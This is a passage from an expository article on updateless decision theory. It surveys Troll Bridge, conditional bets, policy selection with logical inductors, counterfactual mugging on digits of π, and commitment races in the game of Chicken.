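Demski accepts the paraphrase, but he doesn't think an agent should evaluate acts this way. He compares the problem to chess. A player considering a move can't start by assuming that only a lunatic would make it, and that the rest of her moves will therefore be terrible. She has to work out where the move leads before she can tell whether it is crazy. Otherwise she might reject a good move just because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because she rejects it. The commenter replied that such cases are rare. Demski agreed, but he is using the example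 to find out which account of counterfactuals is right.

Another commenter pointed out that the proof depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when it finds nothing. Demski answers that a sensible agent shouldn't depend so much on its default, and that the troll can adapt. For example, if the agent crosses when there is a tie, the troll also blows up the bridge after ties, and the proof still works.

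Distrusting any proof that goes by way of an inconsistency in PA would produce a very unusual logic, since ordinary logic relies on arguments of this form. Dropping the chicken rule doesn't look promising either. Without it, an agent that reasons by proof can make the more common error of rejecting an action because it has proved it won't take it. Demski calls this a catch-22, because the chicken rule protects agents from one kind of misleading proof but exposes them to another.

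The agent could also suppose that it had been running different code, instead of supposing that its actual code returns something else. This involves no contradiction. But if the code were different, its programmers must have written something different, and whatever led them to do so would have to be different too. An evidential agent might then treat its choice as evidence about its programmers, much as the smoker treats her choice as evidence about the lesion.

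The argument requires the agent's probabilities to respect proofs. An agent that used a prior fixed before it found the proof could still assign a low probability to an explosion conditional on crossing, and so cross. Updateless EDT doesn't specify whether its prior should already contain every provable statement, so it fails Troll Bridge with some priors and passes with others.

### Conditional probability that doesn't follow proofs

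Demski's fullest response is in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, from April 2021. He holds that an agent's counterfactual expectation for an action should equal its expectation conditional on taking that action, because otherwise someone can make a Dutch book against it. But he also thinks that evidential agents are "doing silly things" in Troll Bridge. He proposes keeping the two expectations equal in situations that actually arise, without calculating one from the other, so that they can differ in situations the agent only supposes.

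Suppose the agent in Troll Bridge decides using a separate estimate of what crossing would bring, and this estimate is 10. Suppose also, as the Löb argument does, that the agent's logic has proved that crossing gives −10. The conditional expectation must then drop to −10, but the separate estimate can stay at 10. In this hypothetical situation, the agent crosses because crossing looks good, which isn't a dumb reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone. A proof that crossing is bad therefore no longer makes crossing bad, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Since there is then no such proof, the conditional expectation can also be 10, matching the separate estimate.

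Eisenstat originally drew a more causal conclusion from the example. Demski reports his view that almost any beliefs about what would happen are permissible, provided that the agent's belief about the act it actually takes fits what happens. Besides the Dutch book, Demski objects that an agent with so much freedom can fail to learn.

Take a Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box, and $10 in the large box if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Let q be the agent's probability of one-boxing. Under a physical hypothesis about the boxes, one-boxing is worth 10q and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10q. Under a logical hypothesis, they are worth 10 and 1. If the agent mostly believes the physical hypothesis but one-boxes as an experiment, it gets $10. Under the physical hypothesis, two-boxing would have brought $11, and nothing ever happens to contradict this.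 Traders in the agent's market who bet that two-boxing would bring $1 probably lose their money. They would lose nothing with conditional bets, which are refunded when the condition turns out false. Demski says this still needs checking, but it is a reason to want a theory close to EDT.

He therefore looks for a new kind of conditional bet. A conditional bet on an explosion is a ticket that pays $1 if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up, and that the seller refunds if the agent doesn't cross. Its price serves as the probability of an explosion given crossing. Normally one can build this ticket out of ordinary bets, so its price must equal the probability that the agent crosses and the bridge blows up, divided by the probability that the agent crosses. If crossing has probability 20%, then once the agent's logic has proved that crossing leads to an explosion, "it crosses and the bridge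 blows up" also has probability 20%, so the ticket must cost $1.

Demski would like tickets that are basic contracts, whose prices don't have to respond to such a proof. If the agent crossed many times and the bridge always held, everyone who bought a ticket on an explosion would have lost, and the price could stay low. He calls this a radical rejection of the ratio formula for conditional probability. Philosophers who don't accept the ratio as a definition, such as Hájek, object mainly to cases where it is undefined, but Demski would also depart from it when the condition has positive probability. He expects the agent would still need the chicken rule.

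He said he had not constructed either version in detail. Another way to avoid the problem is to let an agent be a little careless about logic, which can happen to block the Löb argument. He finds this unprincipled, because making the agent reason more carefully would improve its beliefs but worsen its decisions.

### Where the disagreement stands

Whether UDT is updateless EDT depends on what "conditional probability" means. If it means the ratio, and the prior gives probability 1 to everything provable, then equating the two theories implies that UDT refuses to cross the bridge. Dai's formulation doesn't require this, because his mathematical intuition need not follow the ratio. If "conditional probability" instead means whatever distribution gives sensible results once the agent supposes A() = π, the two theories are the same, but only because the term has been defined to make them so.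 Demski's basic tickets would make the claim more interesting, because they would define conditional probability independently, through the bets people would make, while allowing it to differ from the ratio.

Of these writers, Demski comes closest to the identity claim. In the 2021 post he concludes that EDT gives the correct counterfactuals, subject to the repair he still has to work out. He doesn't claim that this yields an updateless theory. He lists updatelessness about logic as a separate open problem, under which he includes counterfactual mugging, transparent Newcomb and XOR blackmail. He reports that Eisenstat has accepted the Dutch book argument and now also favours expectations closer to EDT's.

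Soares and Fallenstein disagree, and describe UDT as a theory of logical counterfactuals. They think conditioning on A() = π runs into EDT's old difficulties again. But they don't claim to know what a logical counterfactual is, and they allow that there may be no satisfactory way to reason about one. Functional decision theory also needs a way to do this.

Dai has not chosen between the two. In his 2023 post, he lists "logical conditionals vs counterfactuals" among the problems that UDT raises and asks how to define each and whether the definitions lead to reasonable decisions. As far as he knew, nobody had found a definitive solution to any problem on the list. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track, and by then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory.

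## Priors over mathematical facts and how early to fix the policy

An agent that conditions on what its own program returns also needs probabilities for other mathematical facts, including ones it could work out with more time. Counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin shows why it matters which of these facts the prior already contains. The predictor picks the trillionth digit of π without knowing whether it is even or odd. An even digit counts as tails and an odd digit as heads, with the same $100 and $10,000 at stake. The predictor then calculates the digit, finds that it is even, and asks for the $100.

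Before the calculation, even and odd look equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it is with an ordinary coin. But a prior that obeys standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every provable fact, including that the digit is even. Under such a prior, V(pay) = −$100 and V(refuse) = $0, so the agent refuses. The agent also refuses under Meacham's prior, which excludes all evidence about the physical world, if that prior includes all of mathematics.

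An agent that pays must therefore judge from beliefs that are uncertain about something it could calculate. Real agents start out with such beliefs, since none initially knows the trillionth digit, but the beliefs change as the agent thinks. Paying is the better policy as long as the probability of an odd digit is above 1/101. As the calculation proceeds, that probability falls from 50% towards zero, and once it drops below 1/101 the agent is no longer willing to pay, although it has observed nothing. Thinking longer is a kind of updating, as Demski remarks in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), and an updateless agent is supposed to avoid updating.

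Ignoring every calculation seems wrong too. In *UDT1.01*, a series of posts about a version of UDT that a computer could run, Diffractor (2024) imagines that the predictor cites the third digit of π, which is 4, when asking for money. Hardly anyone would pay. But someone who knows six digits might want to commit now to paying when the predictor cites later digits, even if she has memorised them by then. A child who knew no digits could have made the same commitment about the third.

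A commenter there thought the difficulty of the calculation was irrelevant, and that the agent should ask whether the predictor had already done it and would really have paid. Such doubts are a good reason to refuse many of these offers, since a predictor who knew the digits could cite only even ones. Soto suggests that the predictor ask the agent for a random number before explaining the game, then use the digit in that position. Even with this safeguard, the agent has to decide how much mathematics its prior should contain.

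### Why a logical inductor has no prior to return to

After an ordinary coin toss, an agent's beliefs are its earlier beliefs conditional on the result, so it can recover the earlier ones, which covered both results and what would follow from each. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) points out that a logical inductor doesn't update this way. Its probabilities on day 1,000 are not its probabilities on day 10 conditional on what it has proved since.

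Garrabrant shows the drawback of this with a game in which an agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1. A predictor is much more powerful than the agent but does not know the bit, and thinks both values equally likely. The agent takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the bit is 1, it also receives $100, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1, which has an expected value of 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50. Always taking the $10 is worth $10.

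An agent that acts on its latest beliefs always takes the ten. If the bit is 0, it gains nothing from the predictor's expectations. If the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. Garrabrant compares this to poker, and to people who refuse to answer a question even when they have nothing to hide, so that their silence reveals nothing when they do. With ordinary uncertainty, an agent could solve the problem by choosing a policy using its prior. Garrabrant says nobody knows how to do the same when the uncertainty is about mathematics.

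### Choosing a policy with early beliefs

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, offers a workaround in which early beliefs take the place of the missing prior. The agent faces a series of problems, numbered by n, and has time to run its inductor for n days before acting on problem n. It proceeds as follows:

1. Run the inductor for a much shorter time, f(n) days. One possible choice is f(n) = log(n), which for n = 1,000,000 is about 20 days if the logarithm is to base 2.
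2. List some policies. Each is a program that takes the inductor's prices on day n and returns an act.
3. Using the prices on day f(n), estimate the expected utility conditional on adopting each policy, and choose the policy with the highest.
4. Run the inductor on to day n, give its prices to the chosen program, and do what the program returns.

This is updateless EDT with the early prices as the prior and the later prices as the observation. The agent can still use what it works out after day f(n). For example, one policy on the list might be "take whichever act looks best by the prices on day n", which is a good policy in most problems.

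Demski adds some safeguards. The agent occasionally adopts a random policy, so every policy on the list has a positive probability and the market learns how each one fares. In the five-and-ten problem, this is enough for the agent to learn to take the ten. The list of policies must also grow slowly, because otherwise the market would have poor estimates for most policies, and the policy with the highest estimate would often be one whose estimate was too high. Statements about problem n may be too long for the market to trade so early, so the agent estimates how each policy does on average over all the problems for which the first run has the same length.

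Suppose the inductor needs 500 days to compute the trillionth digit of π. On day 20 it still assigns about 50% each to even and odd, so the agent adopts a policy of paying. By day 1,000,000 the agent knows the digit is even, but it still pays. If f grows more slowly, the agent also pays on digits that are easier to compute, but it chooses its policies with cruder beliefs. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, since an agent that pays on easy digits must take seriously some mathematical possibilities that look crazy.

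### Agent Simulates Predictor

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is at least as capable as the agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the forecast exactly. Suppose the predictor runs the inductor for 1,000 days, then puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the price of "the agent takes only this box" is at least 95 cents. The agent can run the inductor for 1,000,000 days.

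Suppose an agent decides by its latest beliefs. By day 1,000,000 it has repeated the predictor's calculation, so it is certain what the box contains. The contents are the same conditional on either act, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. Over a long series of such problems, the predictor comes to expect this, so the box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

Now suppose the agent chooses a policy after 20 days. It can't yet tell what the predictor will believe on day 1,000, so the contents of the box are still uncertain and correlated with its choice of policy. The box is almost certainly full conditional on "take one box, whatever the later prices are", and almost certainly empty conditional on "take both". These policies are worth about $1,000,000 and $1,000, so the agent chooses the first. The predictor has plenty of time to repeat a 20-day calculation, so it learns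 which policy the agent chose and fills the box. By day 1,000,000 the agent knows that the box is full, and it takes only that box because it is following its policy.

The agent can do slightly better still. The predictor needs only 95% confidence to fill the box, so the best policy is to take one box with a probability just above 95%, which has an expected value of about $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $1,000,050. If the predictor instead filled the box in proportion to its confidence, each percentage point of probability given to two-boxing would cost the agent $10,000 and gain it $10, so the agent would always take one box.

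The agent must choose its policy in fewer days of computation than the predictor takes to make its forecast. If the first run lasted 2,000 days, the agent would already know the forecast when it chose, and it would choose to take both boxes.

Demski applies the method to other problems with similar results. In XOR blackmail, the agent refuses to pay, because the early beliefs give the disaster the same probability under either policy. In Planting Flowers, a creator inspects an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It plants them if it chooses its policy before it has inferred that it exists. If its starting axioms already describe the agent, it knows from the first day that it exists, and the method fails.

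The method doesn't solve Troll Bridge. With a short first run, the early market just takes longer to find the proof that crossing leads to an explosion. As long as f keeps growing, the market eventually finds it, and from then on the agent crosses only when it explores.

### How early is early enough

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", because he can't say how to choose f. The first run must be long enough for the inductor's beliefs to become sensible and short enough that they don't yet include the fact the agent should ignore. Suppose the inductor's prices are worthless before day 50, it computes the relevant digit of π on day 500, and the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor runs it for 1,000 days:

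| Length of the first run | Mugging with the digit | Agent Simulates Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | could do anything | could do anything |
| 200 days | pays | takes one box |
| 700 days | refuses | takes one box |
| 5,000 days | refuses | takes both |

A first run of 200 days works for both problems. If the inductor could compute the digit by day 30, no length would work for the mugging, because by the time its beliefs were worth using, they would already include the digit. The agent also doesn't know these dates in advance and would have to do some calculation to find them.

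Demski repeats the worry in 2019, because logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early beliefs. Dai's UDT 2 treats policies as programs and lets the agent decide how long to think before it fixes one. An agent with a fixed first run can do much the same by choosing a policy of thinking longer before settling on anything. But in either case, the agent's early beliefs must be good enough for it to recognise how bad they are, or it will commit too soon. Ideally, the early beliefs would allow for everything that later calculation might reveal, so that a policy chosen from them would respond well to all of it. Demski reports that nobody has found beliefs like that.

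Richard Ngo, commenting on the 2017 post, proposed adding another stage. The agent would run the inductor for a very short time, use those beliefs to decide how to use the beliefs of day f(n), and use those in turn to decide how to use the beliefs of day n. Soto replied that he and Demski had tried something similar. Extra stages give the agent more chances to avoid learning what it shouldn't, but the first decision then relies on even cruder beliefs. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution, because "too early" means that the agent has learned too little and "too late" that it has learned too much. An agent could choose the right moment only if it already knew which information it should use.

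Demski would rather rely on human intuitions about what to ignore. An agent that ignores too much may, like the one that worries about lizards, let its actions depend on beings nobody believes in, while one that ignores too little will miss opportunities to cooperate.

### A prior that has seen no theorems

One candidate for a prior over mathematics is a universal inductor, which is a logical inductor that is given no proofs and whose prices form a proper probability distribution at every stage. Conditioned on the theorems of Peano Arithmetic, it behaves like a logical inductor that has been given those theorems over time, so it seems to be a prior an agent could return to. *Doubts about Updatelessness* works out how it treats a mathematical coin.

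The predictor uses a distant binary digit of some constant. If the digit is 0, it asks the agent for $1. If the digit is 1, it gives the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid on a 0. The agent judges its policies by a universal inductor's limiting probabilities, conditional on a long initial stretch of the digits. Because the inductor gives the whole true sequence a positive probability, conditioning on enough initial digits leaves little probability on any other sequence, and the agent becomes almost certain of the distant digit too.

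If the digit is 1, the agent adopts the policy of paying, which is worth almost $2 because the agent is nearly sure that nobody will ask it to pay. If the digit is 0, paying is worth almost −$1, so the agent refuses. It therefore collects $2 when the digit is 1 and loses nothing when the digit is 0, which is better than always paying.

However, to decide whether to pay the $2, the predictor must work out what the agent would do if the digit were 0, when in fact it is 1. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that this question may have no answer. The inductor's traders calculate the digit in countless ways, including encrypted methods, approximations, and programs that check their own work. Changing the digit consistently would mean changing everything connected with it, and eventually all of mathematics. The question makes no more sense than asking what a program that factorises matrices would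 do if matrices had no factorisations.

A predictor could still change only the most obvious calculations of the digit and run the agent with those changes. Suppose the true digit is 1. Most of the money in one agent's market belongs to traders whose calculations the predictor fails to recognise. In the altered simulation this agent still believes that the digit is 1, so its policy is to pay, and the predictor rewards it. A second agent's traders calculate the digit in the obvious way, so in the simulation it believes that the digit is 0, refuses to pay and gets nothing. The two agents may make decisions in the same way and differ only in how they do arithmetic. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair, and that updatelessness about mathematics has more to do with controlling the predictor's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds.

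The same discussion contains a more useful result about when to learn before choosing a policy. Suppose an auxiliary bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. The predictor asks for $1 if the second bit is 0, and gives $2 if it is 1 to an agent that would have paid. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. An agent that looks at the auxiliary bit first can do better:

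- If the auxiliary bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25, so it pays.
- If the auxiliary bit is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so it refuses.

On average, the agent makes 0.5 × $1.25 = $0.625. But this requires the predictor to keep the auxiliary bit at its actual value when it predicts what the agent would have done on the other result. If the predictor also changes the auxiliary bit, the agent does better by settling its policy before looking.

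In general, an agent loses nothing by learning whatever the predictor holds fixed, and should then choose a policy for the rest. This gives a reason to ignore the trillionth digit but learn, for example, how to multiply. The proof applies to ordinary probability and doesn't quite carry over to logical inductors. The agent also has to know what the predictor holds fixed, and with a mathematical coin it may be unable to tell.

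### Thinking in proportion to the question

Diffractor distinguishes the third digit of π from the trillionth by limiting how long the early self may think about each question. The time should be proportional to the length of the question. A trillion takes 13 digits to write and a quadrillion takes 16, so an agent gets only slightly longer for the quadrillionth digit than for the trillionth. That is far too little time to compute either, so the agent pays. It can easily find the third digit in the time allowed, so it refuses. It also refuses if the predictor uses the parity of 206,892,346 as the coin, because anyone can see at once that the number is even.

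A side effect is that the wording of the question matters. If the predictor says "1 + 1 + 1 + …" until it reaches a billion, the agent has time to compute the billionth digit while it listens, and then refuses to pay. Diffractor counts this as a merit. But two predictors who play the same game with the same digit can get different answers, and the effect doesn't show that the agent's reason for paying is related to the question's length.

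To apply the rule, the agent needs early beliefs about questions it won't hear until much later. An ordinary logical inductor can't supply them, because by any given day it has considered only a limited set of statements, and its prices for the others may be unreliable. It also can't go back and work out the price of one statement separately, because every price may depend on every other.

Diffractor's remedy is a market with infinitely many floors, modeled on Hilbert's hotel. Each floor holds the statements of one length. Traders may look only at prices on their own floor or lower ones, from the same day or earlier, and they take their money with them as they move up. Each price then depends on finitely many others, so the agent can calculate what its early self would have believed about a statement nobody had mentioned. Diffractor says that other technical obstacles remain, and that he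 got lost in the details while trying to make the whole decision procedure behave sensibly.

The series also discusses a problem that arises even without mathematical uncertainty. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, with two possible observations before each decision after the first and two possible acts each time. There are 1,023 observation histories after which it might have to act, and so 2¹⁰²³ policies, more than 10³⁰⁷. The chance of each observation may also depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. A prior that covers every such dependence needs a separate set of probabilities for each policy. Diffractor complains that theorists put all this knowledge into the prior without explaining where it came from, and then describe the agent as updateless.

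He argues that no agent can learn to do well in every environment of this kind, since some of them reward exactly one policy and punish all the rest. Progress therefore requires a narrower class of environments. The series assumes, roughly, that the effects of small policy changes in different situations add up. It also seeks a policy that no small change would improve, rather than the best policy, which brings back the coordination problems of UDT1. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post, the assumption helps reduce the computation needed to plan over a fixed period, although that computation still grows exponentially. According to the series page, the eighth of ten posts will give an algorithm, but in December 2025 the page listed only the first five.

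### Races to commit

An early choice of policy is most useful against opponents who update. In the game of Chicken from the section on priors, suppose the other driver, Bob, has the same utilities as Alice, so each loses 10 units of utility in a crash and 1 by giving way to the other. If Bob works out what Alice will do and then picks his best reply, she can choose the policy of daring whatever he does, and he will swerve.

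Now suppose both are updateless. Each has to choose a policy without first learning the other's. If Alice's prior gives probability p to Bob's swerving when her policy is to dare, daring is worth −10 × (1 − p) to her. Swerving always gives her at least −1, so she dares if p is above 90%. If Bob's prior is equally optimistic, he dares too, and they crash, even though each chose the best policy by his or her own prior.

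Soto explains why Alice, given her prior, may expect to do better by not thinking about Bob before she decides. If she works out that Bob will dare, she will want to swerve. If Bob can foresee that she would think this through and swerve, he has a reason to dare. Even a few seconds of thinking about the game's incentives amounts to a crude simulation of the other driver. Each of them can therefore expect to gain by committing before thinking any further, which turns the game into a race to commit first. Demski describes it as a race "to make the most uninformed decision". The race also leaves each driver with less time and worse beliefs for choosing a whole policy, which is harder than choosing an act.

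An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing only her own. Chicken has one where Alice dares and Bob swerves, and another where Bob dares and Alice swerves. Choosing policies lets an agent coordinate with its own copies, because they all run the same calculation from the same prior. Alice and Bob don't share a prior, and neither can tell from their own prior which equilibrium they are in. Demski draws a parallel with moral theories in which people choose rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Alice and Bob would be behind separate veils, and neither could tell whether the other was ignorant of the same facts.

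Players normally find out which equilibrium they are in by learning how others behave, either from past games or by playing the game repeatedly in imagination. But an updateless agent isn't supposed to learn before it chooses. If it makes an exception and learns from imagined rounds, the players are effectively playing a repeated game. By the folk theorem, patient players in a repeated game can reach a great many equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone. Demski therefore concludes that neither choosing policies nor learning determines which equilibrium agents will reach, though he thinks agents need to learn.

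He had met the same difficulty in 2017, when he considered two policy-selecting agents in the prisoner's dilemma. He thought each might cooperate with a slightly higher probability than it expected from the other. But this isn't an equilibrium, because each would do better by cooperating slightly less. In 2019 he still thought it wise to be updateless about physical facts but not about mathematical ones. He was uncomfortable treating the two differently, and suggested building agents that learn to behave updatelessly where it helps.

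A commenter under Soto's post accepted the division. An agent that always updates on its calculations never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it can still take one box in many problems like Newcomb's. It loses money in muggings with a mathematical coin, but the commenter expected these to be rare. Soto answered that bargaining can have the same structure as the mugging, as the race in Chicken shows, so the cases aren't rare. He also doubted that learning a fact by calculation is sharply distinct from learning it by observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine.

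Another commenter thought the line was clear enough, since an agent with unlimited computing power would still learn from observation but could work out all the mathematics by itself. Even if the line is clear, Soto's other point still holds. An agent that updates on its calculations is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, and it has no way to make everyone adopt its rule.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, others can exploit the dependence as before. If it doesn't, the agent has chosen its policy in ignorance. Even an agent with no reason to fear information has to decide beforehand which information will affect its actions.

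Several commenters thought that clever agents would find a way around this. In one proposal, the drivers first try to agree on a fair arrangement, such as an even chance for each to be the one who dares, which is worth −0.5 to both. If Bob refuses and commits to daring, Alice dares with a small probability d. Bob then gets −10d on average, so any d above 5% leaves him worse off than the fair arrangement. At d = 5%, Alice loses 1.45 on average, compared with 1 if she always swerved.

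Soto has some sympathy with this but doesn't think it solves the problem. Bob may have a different idea of what is fair, or may have committed to punishing anyone who uses Alice's. Whether her threat works depends on what Bob believed when he chose his policy, and he may have chosen it before he considered her threat.

Soto disputes the claim that superintelligent AI systems will avoid such conflicts because they will be updateless. He grants that most thinking may be safe in practice, and that an early system could notice this before committing to anything. But he thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most of these systems will settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or find it easy to avoid races to commit. More intelligence helps with a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but he compares bargaining with other superintelligences to beating a copy of oneself,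 which gets harder as one improves.
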